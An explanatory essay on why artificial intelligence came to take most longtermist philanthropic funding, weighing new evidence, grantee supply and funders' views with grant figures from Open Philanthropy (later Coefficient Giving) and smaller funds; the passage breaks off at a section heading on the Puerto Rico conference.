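# Why AI's Share of Longtermist Funding Grew: Evidence, Grantee Supply or Funders' Views

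## What is longtermist funding, and how could AI's rising share be explained?

Longtermist funding is philanthropic money meant mainly to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future. It pays for work on a handful of possible catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the misuse or failure of artificial intelligence (AI), and for training people to do that work. AI received a small share of this money in 2015 and most of it by 2025. The shift could be due to new evidence about AI, growth in the number of organisations fit to receive grants, or the convictions of a few people who controlled the money.

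Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly, or matter most, when we decide what to do. Strong longtermism is the view that they matter most. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue for strong longtermism on the grounds that an enormous number of people could live in the future, even on conservative estimates, and that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens. If both premises hold, slightly improving humanity's chance of survival can outweigh a large benefit to people alive now. Thornley's *Summary* of an earlier paper by Greaves and MacAskill distinguishes a claim about which actions have the most value from a claim about what we ought to do. A philanthropist deciding where to give needs only the claim about value.

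Neither premise is about AI. The chapter's abstract, published in 2021, lists guiding the development of AI as one of four examples, alongside reducing the risk of extinction, preventing climate change, and investing money for later use. A longtermist who thought AI harmless would give the same money to another cause, such as pandemic preparedness. So the ethics can explain why a longtermist budget exists, but not how funders divide it.

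### The causes and the donors

Money for AI risk goes to technical research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, to work on law and policy, and to organisations that test systems for dangerous abilities. Biosecurity grants aim at the worst pandemics, especially engineered ones, through better detection, protective equipment and research into disinfecting indoor air. Smaller sums go to preventing nuclear war and to other possible catastrophes, such as a conflict between great powers. Funders also pay for "field-building" or "capacity building": career advice, mentoring for new researchers, university groups. Some donors support what they call broad longtermism, meaning work that should improve humanity's prospects whichever danger comes first, such as better institutions. In 2021 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) described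 this as the most pressing gap in the allocation, on estimates for 2019 that its author called extremely rough. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good; 80,000 Hours is its careers-advice organisation.)

AI's share is the money given for AI risk in a year divided by all longtermist funding in that year. Both amounts depend on how grants are labelled. Much field-building money trains people for careers in AI safety, and an analyst can count it as AI or list it separately. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (Rubens, 2025) counts the largest funder's grants as longtermist only if they are for AI, pandemics or the science that supports pandemic work. Labels can also hide AI grants. After Maule published *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a reader calculated from the largest funder's database that it had given AI only $1.8 million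 so far that year. Maule replied that the downloadable file kept just one label per grant, so one AI grant of more than $13 million appeared only under "Longtermism".

That largest funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give on the advice of Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The couple's fortune supplied most of the $7 billion that the organisation has given away so far, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. That sum covers global health and farm animals as well as longtermist causes. In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), explained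 that staff did not see AI and pandemics as only long-term issues. A donor can therefore pay for this work without accepting longtermism, and the money still counts as longtermist funding.

Four other sources recur in the record:

- **The Survival and Flourishing Fund** is the main channel for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. It relies on panels of recommenders. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts its 2025 round at about $34 million, with 86% for AI and 7% for biosecurity.
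- **The Long-Term Future Fund** pools gifts from many smaller donors and makes modest grants, often to individual researchers.
- **The FTX Future Fund** spent the money of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until the exchange collapsed in late 2022.
- **Longview Philanthropy** advises wealthy donors and runs a pooled fund that anyone can pay into.

### How a funder compares causes

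Open Philanthropy chooses causes by three criteria. Importance is the scale of the harm or benefit at stake. Neglectedness is how little others, especially other philanthropists, already do about it. Tractability is how far extra effort would make a difference. A common way to make them exact is to write each as a ratio, so that the units cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

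The three terms correspond to importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and their product is the marginal return, the good done by the next dollar. Neglectedness matters because the same sum increases a smaller field's funding by a larger percentage. A million dollars adds 10% to a field with ten million and 0.1% to a field with a billion.

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky applied the criteria to AI for Open Philanthropy, which he then led, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He considered AI important because he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He judged the field highly neglected because the only large private funder he knew of was Elon Musk, who had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new non-profit research company. Tractability had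 long been his main reservation, because transformative AI might also be more than a century away. He used the criteria to organise his judgement, but the inputs were his own estimates, and another careful reader could have chosen different ones.

### Three explanations

The case for **changed evidence** is that a funder that wants to do the most good should spend more on AI if it turns out to be nearer or more dangerous than people thought. Timelines, the estimates of when transformative AI or a similar milestone will arrive, shortened as systems improved, and people with no prior attachment to the cause noticed. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger, who joined the organisation to work on global health, recalls doubting that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He concedes that people with short timelines had predicted events much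 better than he had. On this account, the funders' early bets look like good forecasting, and any attentive donor would have increased AI funding later as they did.

**Grantee supply** is the stock of organisations and projects that a funder judges good enough to pay for. A donor may be convinced for years that a cause matters but have nowhere to send the money. Berger's letter describes the early years as short of both talent and strategic clarity. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that trained newcomers in AI safety research. The first cohort of what became MATS, a training programme, had five fellows; today it takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. In 2024 Berger estimated that the set of catastrophic-risk projects good enough to fund had been growing by about 50% a year, although he saw early signs of slowing. *Is effective altruism growing?*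 (Todd, 2021) described a funding "overhang", in which committed money grew faster than the number of people able to use it. If AI organisations matured faster than those in biosecurity or nuclear policy, AI's share would rise even if funders' views stayed the same.

Grantee supply is closely related to absorptive capacity and grantmaker capacity. Absorptive capacity is how much more money existing grantees could spend without a large fall in results. Grantmaker capacity is the staff time a funder has for finding, checking and approving grants. It can run short even when good projects are plentiful. For example, Berger reports that between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's giving on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold while the staff who handled it only doubled.

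AI's share may have grown because of **funders' views**. No market or vote determines the right weight for AI, and two informed people can read the same papers and differ by a factor of ten. When one couple supplies most of the money, the share depends heavily on whose judgement they trust. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund operated among many of the same grantees as Open Philanthropy, yet it gave AI roughly a fifth of its first $97 million or so of longtermist grants. A reader of Maule's data found that about $20 million went to AI and $30 million to biosecurity, with the rest spread over aims as varied as economic growth and support for exceptional individuals. If Bankman-Fried's fortune had been real and lasting, AI's share of the whole field might have been different for reasons unrelated to AI.

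All three explanations can be partly true, and they affect one another. Funders who were convinced early paid for the training programmes that later produced more potential grantees. Grantees' research then became part of the evidence that persuaded sceptics. A rise in AI's share in 2024 may therefore stem from a funder's belief in 2016, even if that year's accounts suggest it was simply due to more good applications.

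### An illustration with logarithmic returns

A simple model shows why the share alone cannot settle the matter. It is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real funder.

Returns are logarithmic when each doubling of the money in a field buys about the same amount of extra progress. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed this as a rough law for areas made up of many disparate problems. People tend to work on the cheap problems first, and the costs of the rest span several orders of magnitude, so progress continues but each step costs more. Berger wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default when it lacks clear data.

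In a simple model, spending x dollars on a cause does w × ln(x) of good, where w is how much the funder thinks progress on that cause is worth. The next dollar then does w/x of good. If w/x is higher for AI than for biosecurity, the funder should move money from biosecurity to AI until the two are equal, which happens when spending is proportional to the weights w.

With a budget of $200 million and weights of 3 for AI and 1 for biosecurity, AI gets three quarters ($150 million) and biosecurity gets $50 million. At this split, the next dollar does equal good in both areas (3/150 = 1/50). The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

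| What is different | AI | Biosecurity | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, weights 3 to 1 | $150M | $50M | 75% |
| New evidence doubles AI's weight, 6 to 1 | $171M | $29M | 86% |
| Weights 3 to 1, but AI grantees can absorb only $100M | $100M | $100M | 50% |
| Weights 3 to 1, and AI grantees can absorb $150M | $150M | $50M | 75% |
| New decision-maker with weights 9 to 1 | $180M | $20M | 90% |

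Suppose an outsider sees AI's share rise from 50% to 75%. The funder may have favoured a 3 to 1 split all along and waited for AI organisations to grow. It may have been indifferent between the causes until it saw new evidence. Or a decision-maker who thought the causes equal may have handed over to one who favoured AI. A loss of wealth could also raise the share. If AI grantees can absorb only $100 million and the budget falls from $200 million to $133 million, biosecurity takes the whole cut and AI's share reaches 75% with no increase in AI funding. The grants database would show the same percentage in every case. New evidence and a new decision-maker are even harder to tell apart, because both appear in the algebra as a change in w.

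The 50% case also assumes that the funder gives biosecurity whatever money AI grantees cannot use. A more patient funder might keep biosecurity at $50 million and save the other $50 million. AI's share would then be two thirds, even with the same beliefs and grantees.

It is fair to object that these results depend on assuming logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt expected the logarithmic law to break down at the very start and very end of a field. He cited work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a square-root pattern in young fields, though it measured progress by counting first-rate contributors. Under a square root, the money goes in proportion to the squares of the weights, so weights of 3 to 1 give AI 90%, the same share the logarithmic model gives for an enthusiast with weights of 9 to 1. This matters in practice because AI safety was a young field for most of this period. Open Philanthropy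 does not use one curve everywhere either. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* notes that in 2021 the funder modelled returns to GiveWell's grants with a curve that flattens much more slowly than a logarithm. The more slowly returns fall, the more a modest difference in weights skews the budget.

Under logarithmic returns, every cause with a positive weight also gets some money, because the first dollars in an empty field do a great deal of good. To an outsider, this can look like hedging, which means funding causes that would matter most if one's main belief turned out wrong. Open Philanthropy hedges through a separate policy called worldview diversification, in which it divides its budget among sets of moral and empirical assumptions instead of backing only the one that looks best.

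### Signs that would tell the explanations apart

AI's share of funding cannot by itself separate the explanations, but the order of events can help. If published forecasts shortened and grants followed, that favours changed evidence. If organisations were already turning away good applicants before the grants arrived, that would point to supply, and a jump in spending soon after a change of staff would point to funders' views. The order can still mislead, because some funders were persuaded years before the public breakthroughs. Berger notes that some of his colleagues already gave a high probability to breakthroughs like those of 2022 and 2023 and so found them less surprising.

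An unspent AI budget can be a sign that a funder has found too few grantees. In that case, its spending can grow later without any change in its views. Budgets also go unspent when there are too few grantmakers, when a donor's shares have fallen, or when a funder deliberately saves for a later year. These other causes leave evidence in hiring plans, asset values and stated policy, respectively.

The cost-effectiveness bar is the minimum expected good per dollar that a grant needs to be funded. If AI spending grows while the bar stays put or rises, more good projects may have appeared, or the funder may now think AI matters more, since that judgment is part of its estimate of expected good. If the funder doubles the weight it gives AI, every AI project's score doubles, and many old proposals clear an unchanged bar. To tell these explanations apart, it is better to check whether the funder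 now accepts the kind of AI project it used to reject. Changes in the bar across all causes at once are better evidence of changes in the funder's wealth. Open Philanthropy roughly doubled its global health bar after its assets fell by about half in 2022, and *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* reports that the funder halved the bar in 2026, when it expected a great deal of new money.

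Agreement among funders who decide separately would suggest that evidence or supply explains the shift, because one person's enthusiasm cannot determine what several funders do. Agreement is even stronger evidence if funders take each other's giving into account, because those with similar priorities may then have reason to fund different causes. *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* argues that donors should consider everyone's total giving and fill the gaps. Suppose the large funder has put $180 million into AI and $20 million into biosecurity, and a smaller donor with $20 million thinks AI should get three times as much as biosecurity. That donor would want the combined $220 million split into $165 million for AI and $55 million for biosecurity. AI already has more than $165 million, so the whole gift should go to biosecurity. Small funders who follow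 the large one into AI must therefore rate AI very highly or ignore the total.

Funders may also be herding, which means following others' choices instead of their own information. Longtermist funders read the same papers and know one another, so few of them are strictly independent. The reasons they give help a little in judging whether they are herding, because others can check any observable event they cite. For example, *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, by Founders Pledge, announced over $1 million for projects on the risks of advanced AI and cited the ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos to break into computer networks on its own.

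Finally, sceptics may have changed their minds. We learn little from people who were convinced from the start, since they would have favoured AI whatever happened next. Converts such as Berger are more informative, particularly because global health, where he had spent most of his career, competed with catastrophic risks for the same donors' money. But his change of mind is more relevant to the size of the longtermist budget than to its split between AI and biosecurity. A biosecurity specialist who came to think that the next dollar should go to AI would be the best evidence about the split. The timing must also fit, since someone who changed their mind in 2023 cannot have caused a rise that began in 2017.

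## How much did AI's share rise?

No one publishes a yearly series of AI's share of longtermist funding, so estimates have to combine public grant lists, the funders' own totals and a few outsiders' figures, which do not all count the same things. Together, they suggest that AI received a little under half of longtermist money in the late 2010s. By 2024, AI received about 85% of what the largest funder gave to AI and biosecurity combined, and the share was almost the same in 2025. Most of the rise seems to have come between 2022 and 2024.

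The table gives two measures of AI's share. The two-cause share is AI money divided by AI and biosecurity money together. It leaves out smaller causes such as nuclear war, but it is the only measure the sources support for both the start and the end of the period. The full share is AI money divided by all longtermist money in the same count. A dash means there is no usable figure.

| Period | Funder | What the count covers | AI | Biosecurity | Two-cause share | Full share |
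|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021, yearly average | Open Philanthropy | Grants with the AI label on its website, in 2020 dollars | $31M | – | – | – |
| 2017–2019, yearly average | All known funders | Open Philanthropy's database plus a guess for other donors | $40M | $41M | 49% | 43% |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Grants with the AI label | $64M | – | – | – |
| Early 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Published grants; the range depends on labels | $15–28M | $14M | 51–66% | 35–66% |
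| Early 2022 | Open Philanthropy and FTX Future Fund | The same, plus FTX's grants | $35–48M | $44M | 44–52% | 25–34% |
| 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | An outsider's guess | $4M | – | – | about 65% |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Its own total for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | $30M | 85% | – |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | The same | $351M | $65M | 84% | – |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | An outsider's sorting of 89 grantees | $29M | $2.6M | 92% | 86% |
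| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | AI: expected for the full year; biosecurity: so far | over $1,000M | over $150M | roughly 82–87% | – |

### Before 2022

Open Philanthropy made its first longtermist grant in 2015, as a reader noted under Maule's dataset, *Historical EA funding data*. The best guide to the following years is the trend line in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022), which converted the 107 grants labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" on the funder's website to 2020 dollars and fitted a straight line to the yearly totals. The line rises by $9.3 million a year.

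The yearly average in the table is calculated from the line's projection for 2025, which was $105 million. Removing the assumed inflation of 1.75% a year gives about $96 million in 2020 dollars. Subtracting seven years of growth at $9.3 million a year leaves about $31 million for 2018. This is also the average for 2015 to 2021, because 2018 is the middle year and a fitted line always passes through the average of its data. On this line, AI grants rise from about $3 million in 2015 to $59 million in 2021.

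The line explains only 42% of the variation between years. The only actual total comes from a 2021 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which asked users to predict the total of the funder's AI grants for that year. The median forecast was $50 million, and the total was $64.1 million.

Calculating AI's share also requires figures for other causes, which 80,000 Hours provides. Its estimates, nominally for 2019, average Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019 and add a guess of $30 million a year for all other longtermist and movement-building donors. They put annual funding at $40 million for AI, $41 million for biosecurity, $11 million for other catastrophic risks and $1.8 million for remaining long-term work. On these estimates, AI received 43% of about $94 million.

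A further $26 million went to building the effective altruism movement, to work on rationality and to research on how to compare causes. It is unknown how much of this was for AI. If all of it was longtermist but none of it was for AI, AI's full share falls to 33%. If all of it was AI fieldbuilding, the full share is 55% and the two-cause share is 62%. So "a little under half" could be off by about ten points in either direction.

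### Early 2022

A reader of Maule's data broke down $139.5 million of longtermist grants from the first part of 2022 by cause. Open Philanthropy gave about $42 million of this: $26.2 million labelled "Longtermism", $14.4 million for biosecurity and $1.8 million for AI. The "Longtermism" figure included one misfiled AI grant of more than $13 million, and moving it brings Open Philanthropy's AI total to about $15 million. Counting every other "Longtermism" grant as AI would raise the total to $28 million, but the label also covered other work, such as $3 million for short videos by the educational animation studio Kurzgesagt. The true figure is therefore somewhere between $15 million and $28 million.

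On those figures, AI received between 51% and 66% of Open Philanthropy's combined AI and biosecurity funding. Including the FTX Future Fund, which gave more to biosecurity than to AI, lowers AI's share to between 44% and 52%. So AI and biosecurity were still roughly level across the two funders, as they had been in 2017 to 2019. If AI's share had risen steadily since 2015, AI would have been well ahead by then.

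This comparison is tentative because it rests on about half a year of grants. The definition also changed between 2022 and 2024. The 2024 total includes fieldbuilding, while the 2022 figures leave out grants that Open Philanthropy filed under growing the effective altruism community. In the 2017–2019 figures, counting all $26 million of movement-building and related money as AI raised the two-cause share from 49% to 62%. A change of that size would explain about a third of the rise to 85%.

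Open Philanthropy's AI grants grew more than forecasters expected. In July 2022, the Metaculus community predicted that the funder would give $70 million in AI grants in 2025, and the trend line pointed to $105 million. In 2025 it gave $157 million to technical safety research alone.

### From 2024 to 2026

For these years the best figures are the funder's own. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which appeared in September, puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Biosecurity received $30 million and then $65 million. The division is simple:

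2024: 168 ÷ (168 + 30) = 85%

2025: 351 ÷ (351 + 65) = 84%

The funder's spending on AI doubled in 2025, but AI's share did not change because spending on biosecurity doubled too. By this count, the funder's priorities did not shift between the two causes, although the AI total alone would suggest a sharp shift.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026, and by September it had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. Because the two amounts cover different periods, AI's share can only be estimated as a range. It would be about 87% for the year if biosecurity received nothing more, and about 82% if biosecurity grants continued at the pace of the first eight months. Both figures are close to the 85% of 2024. The AI total was hard to predict even within Coefficient Giving. In March 2026, Berger wrote in its 2025 letter that AI giving might not "increase dramatically"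 that year, but in August alone the funder committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

It is unclear whether these totals include AI governance, meaning work on laws, company policies and international agreements. The September post does not name it in the count. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes the technical safety, governance and policy, and capacity-building teams separately, which suggests that governance is missing. But the September post gives a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, as an example of growth, and Berger had discussed Epoch under the governance team's work. If governance is missing, AI's true share is higher than 85%. Adding a hypothetical $50 million for governance in 2024 would raise it to 88%.

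Technical safety research made up less than half of the AI total in both years. Coefficient Giving reports $46 million for it in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. (Berger had earlier put the 2024 figure at "roughly $50 million", so the funder's numbers differ by a few million between reports.) The rest of the AI total, covering security, fieldbuilding and perhaps governance, therefore came to $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025. Technical research more than tripled, while the rest grew by about 60%.

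This split matters for the claim that AI's share stood still. If we compare technical safety alone with biosecurity, AI's share rose from 61% in 2024 to 71% in 2025. But that comparison goes too far by leaving out mentoring and career programmes on the grounds that they serve every cause.

The mentoring and career programmes that Berger lists mostly deal with AI, such as BlueDot Impact's online courses on transformative AI, so the broad count is probably closer to the truth. But it is less certain that AI's share was flat in 2025 than that it was high in both years.

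### Two smaller funders

Also in 2025, about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round went to AI. An outside analyst estimated this share, with a range of 82% to 90%, by reading the websites of the 89 organisations the fund supported and assigning each to one or two causes. Organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI received $28.2 million, and including those that did some AI work raised the total to $30.6 million. He used the midpoint, $29.4 million. Biosecurity received $2.6 million and all other catastrophic risks received $161,000.

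He thought that AI had also been the largest cause in earlier rounds, but with less than half of the money, and that nuclear risk and general resilience to catastrophes had received more than they do now. This was an impression, and he had not sorted the earlier rounds as carefully. He also classified each organisation by its work over the past two years, and noticed that many former grantees had recently turned to AI. When an organisation switches to AI, its grant counts towards AI's share even though the fund is still paying the same people.

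There has never been a good public breakdown of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants by cause. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a reader who could see that most of the money was going to AI asked for exact numbers, but the fund had none. An outside estimate put its 2023 grants at $6.7 million, with two thirds for AI, though that share was a guess. In August 2025 a fund manager confirmed, in reply to *Does the Long-Term Future Fund provide funding for anything*, that the fund rarely paid for work outside AI and biosecurity, and that biosecurity grants had also become relatively rare. The managers have since decided to close the fund. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) describes its remit as broadly longtermist but says that in practice it had become mostly about AI. EA Funds, which housed it, has launched a Transformative AI Fund with a narrower remit.

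Both funds moved in the same direction as the largest funder, but neither is big enough to change the overall figure much. Adding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round to Coefficient Giving's totals raises the two-cause share from 84% to 85%. The Long-Term Future Fund has even less effect because it distributes only about $3 million a year, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

### Faults in the data

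Public grant records are delayed and incomplete. A commenter on Jacco Rubens's 2025 update of Maule's data said that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Rubens then raised the funder's figures for 2024 and 2025 to allow for grants that it had not yet published or never would, and warned that they no longer compared well with earlier years. Other funders have similar delays. In December 2023, Ricardo, an Effective Altruism Forum user, found $4.8 million of global health grants for 2022 in EA Funds' database, which later showed $11 million. The newer *EA Grants Database*, which gathers several funders' records automatically, showed no recent grants from Coefficient Giving until a reader noticed and its maker fixed it.

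Late records make a funder seem to be cutting back. Rubens's first version showed effective altruist grantmaking falling steadily since 2022, but he withdrew some of his observations after readers sent him more data. He had estimated GiveWell's 2025 grants by doubling the total for the first half of the year, and one reader pointed out that GiveWell expected to give $155 million more than that. This problem doesn't affect the 85% and 84% figures, because Coefficient Giving took them from its own accounts.

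According to Berger, the funder's database also generally leaves out grants paid for by donors other than Good Ventures, and these donors supplied about 15% of the funds the funder raised or directed in 2024. In 2025 they supplied over $200 million, about a fifth. Much of the outside money in 2024 went to causes other than AI, including a $104 million joint fund against lead poisoning. Using the database alone therefore overstates catastrophic risks' share of the funder's work, but it has little effect on the split between AI and biosecurity.

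Differences in how grants are labelled have caused larger errors. Grilo (2022), in *Linear regressions of the annual amount granted by Open Philanthropy*, used the downloadable file and found that between 2015 and 2021 AI grants grew by $3.1 million a year and biosecurity grants by $3.9 million. With the labels on the website, AI's growth is $9.3 million a year, three times as much. The file listed only three grants under AI and most of the rest under "Longtermism", so a chart of AI's share based on it would have shown the wrong direction of change over those years.

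Funders also record several years of money at once. Open Philanthropy's largest recommendation of 2019 was a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, but *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* notes that Open Philanthropy had already counted the grant in its 2018 review. A chart of annual funding would show a spike in 2018 or 2019, depending on which document it was based on, although the centre would have spent the money over five years. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) adds that organisations account for such grants differently, so adding funders together can mix commitments with payments. For this reason, 80,000 Hours averaged funding over three years.

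The same problem affects the recent totals because they count commitments. Among the grants Coefficient Giving describes, Epoch AI's $68 million covers three years, and the more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, covers two. If every AI grant in 2025 ran for two years and every biosecurity grant for one, AI would have received about $176 million for that year's work and biosecurity $65 million, making AI's share of the two causes' funding 73%. This assumption is unfavorable to AI, since biosecurity grants can also run for several years, but the resulting share is still far above the half AI received from 2017 to 2019.

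A few very large grants can also distort a year. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, about as much as Coefficient gave to all biosecurity work in the year up to September. Most of the catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made were in 2026. Excluding Resolution lowers AI's share for that year by only about two points, because the rest of the AI total is so large. In earlier years, when the AI total was $40 million or $60 million, one very large grant could move the share by tens of points, so it would be unwise to read much into any single year before 2022.

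Finally, the share depends on who counts as a funder. 80,000 Hours counted only donors who give as part of effective altruism. It left out others, such as the Gates Foundation, because it might then have had to include billions of dollars for global health, pandemic prevention and climate change. Including all philanthropic money for pandemics would make AI's share much smaller in every year. The table covers only effective altruist donors, and the explanations for the rise are about their choices.

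### Longtermism's share of all giving

AI's share of longtermist money is easy to confuse with longtermism's share of all money linked to effective altruism, but either can change without the other. In the 80,000 Hours estimates for 2017–2019, longtermist causes received about $94 million out of $416 million, or 23%, and AI alone received 10% of the total. The 80,000 Hours article remarked that it did not seem fair to call the movement dominated by AI. Global health received 44%, much of it from GiveWell's donors, many of whom would not fund other causes. Maule found $2.6 billion of grants on record from 2012 to 2022, with about 63% for global health.

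A fairer comparison over time looks at the largest funder alone. Open Philanthropy gave about $260 million a year in 2017 to 2019. Its longtermist part was somewhere between $64 million and $94 million, depending on how much of the $30 million from other donors went to longtermist causes. That is 25% to 36% of its giving. For the recent years, Coefficient Giving reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%, which implies something like $670 million in 2024. AI and biosecurity together were then about 30% of its giving in 2024 and about 40% in 2025. (The 2025 sum for the two causes is $416 million, by coincidence the same as the estimate for all effective altruist giving in 2019.)

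On these rough numbers, the two shares rose at different times. AI overtook biosecurity between 2022 and 2024, while longtermist causes still received about the same share of the funder's money as in the late 2010s. In 2025, longtermist causes received a larger share, but AI's lead over biosecurity did not change. This fits a commenter's calculation from the first version of Rubens's data, in which longtermist grants fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024 and global health grants by 9%. Longtermism was therefore not gaining on global health before 2025. This is only a rough check, because those percentages include the loss of the FTX Future Fund and predate the corrections for unpublished grants.

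A reader suspected that AI had taken over the longtermist budget and left little for other risks. In what he called "some super quick analysis" of Open Philanthropy's grants, Rubens found that funding for AI had risen, while funding for other catastrophic risks was about the same as over the previous five years or so. He concluded that the extra AI money was either new or had come from causes outside longtermism.

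The other figures mostly support Rubens, at least up to 2024. Biosecurity received about $41 million a year from all donors in 2017 to 2019 and $30 million from Open Philanthropy alone in 2024, so its funding stagnated or shrank a little while AI funding roughly quadrupled. Biosecurity funding has since grown quickly too, so "about the same" no longer describes it. The finding also covers only Open Philanthropy. When another reader objected that several well-known organisations working on other catastrophic risks had shrunk or closed, Rubens replied that his numbers left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds. Both have moved towards AI, and a grantee that depended on them could lose its income even while Open Philanthropy's spending on its cause held steady.

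## Why did Open Philanthropy take up AI in 2015 and 2016?

Open Philanthropy took up AI mainly because Holden Karnofsky, who led it, stopped believing that computer scientists had good unstated reasons for ignoring the danger. In 2012 he argued against donating to the best-known charity working on AI risk, but in 2016 he committed more senior staff time to AI risk than to any other cause. He published his views at each stage, so readers can check his later account against them.

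### Karnofsky's doubts, 2007 to 2012

*Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Karnofsky, 2016) starts in 2007, when Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell. People who would later identify with effective altruism told him about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. Its staff feared that a very powerful AI system would pursue goals that did not match human values, and they thought this problem should be solved before anyone built one. Karnofsky accepted the basic logic but felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, so he gave most weight to how few people with relevant expertise endorsed them. He also thought its staff overestimated their own abilities, since they believed they might build a generally intelligent machine well ahead of anyone else.

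According to a short blog post by GiveWell (2010), he thought the risks and benefits of AI were enormous and regretted that many people laughed at the subject, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

Readers kept asking GiveWell to assess the institute, and in 2012 Karnofsky answered them at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He first objected that the institute's goal was itself dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's most able and experienced people had checked the argument that its "Friendly" superintelligent system was safe, he put the chance of catastrophe from switching it on above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

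Karnofsky then argued that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. In his account, both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. A tool then explains the result to the user, whereas an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. Almost all existing software separated the calculation from the action, so he expected advanced AI to do so too. A very capable tool could then help people solve the safety problem before anyone built an agent, and most of the institute's work would be unnecessary.

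He also thought the institute was poorly run, and that at that point donors would probably help its mission more by withholding money. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not yet been clearly answered in writing.

These arguments rested on Karnofsky's assumption that an important topic usually has a community of credentialed experts. If those experts did not endorse the institute's argument, he thought they most likely had strong counterarguments that they had not bothered to publish. He guessed that these counterarguments resembled his own point about tools and agents. He could check this by asking the experts, since people with strong objections should be able to state them.

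### The ranking of June 2014

Karnofsky began to doubt the inference after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed them, but they did not report concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. In January 2014 his staff began a brief investigation of AI. Over the next few months they spoke with senior computer scientists, including Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State.

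In 2014, AI was not yet a priority. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) ranked biosecurity first, geoengineering second and AI third among the leading contenders. He set aside asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks because humanity has survived them for several hundred thousand years, which suggests that they rarely threaten extinction. Nuclear weapons could do as much harm as his three contenders, but philanthropists already spent tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security, and hundreds of millions on climate change. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than a few million.

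Biosecurity came first because it combined a credible present danger, natural pandemics, with a more speculative future one, engineered pathogens. The American government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation active in the area, so a new donor might influence how the government spent its much larger budget. Geoengineering meant research on cooling the planet artificially and on who should be allowed to do it. Berger reasoned that climate change might be much worse than expected, and that a small country might be able to afford to try geoengineering alone and provoke a conflict. He found only about $10 million a year of identifiable funding worldwide, and scientists told his colleagues that they would do more research if they had more money.

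He placed AI third because most academic researchers did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems, and he was inclined to defer to them. He kept it on the list because he had not seen any credible researchers set out the case for being unconcerned. He suggested paying for such an assessment, even if the majority turned out to be right. If Open Philanthropy did pursue AI, he expected to spend less on it than on the other two. AI also received less staff time. According to a 2014 update by Open Philanthropy, Howie Lempel, who investigated these risks, was studying biosecurity and geoengineering in some depth and AI more lightly.

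Karnofsky disagreed in a note added to Berger's post. He considered AI more promising "to a fairly substantial degree", because the stakes could justify work even if it had a low chance of helping. It was unclear whether researchers were inactive because they were justifiably confident or because nobody had looked properly, but he guessed that nobody had.

### Superintelligence and the Puerto Rico conference

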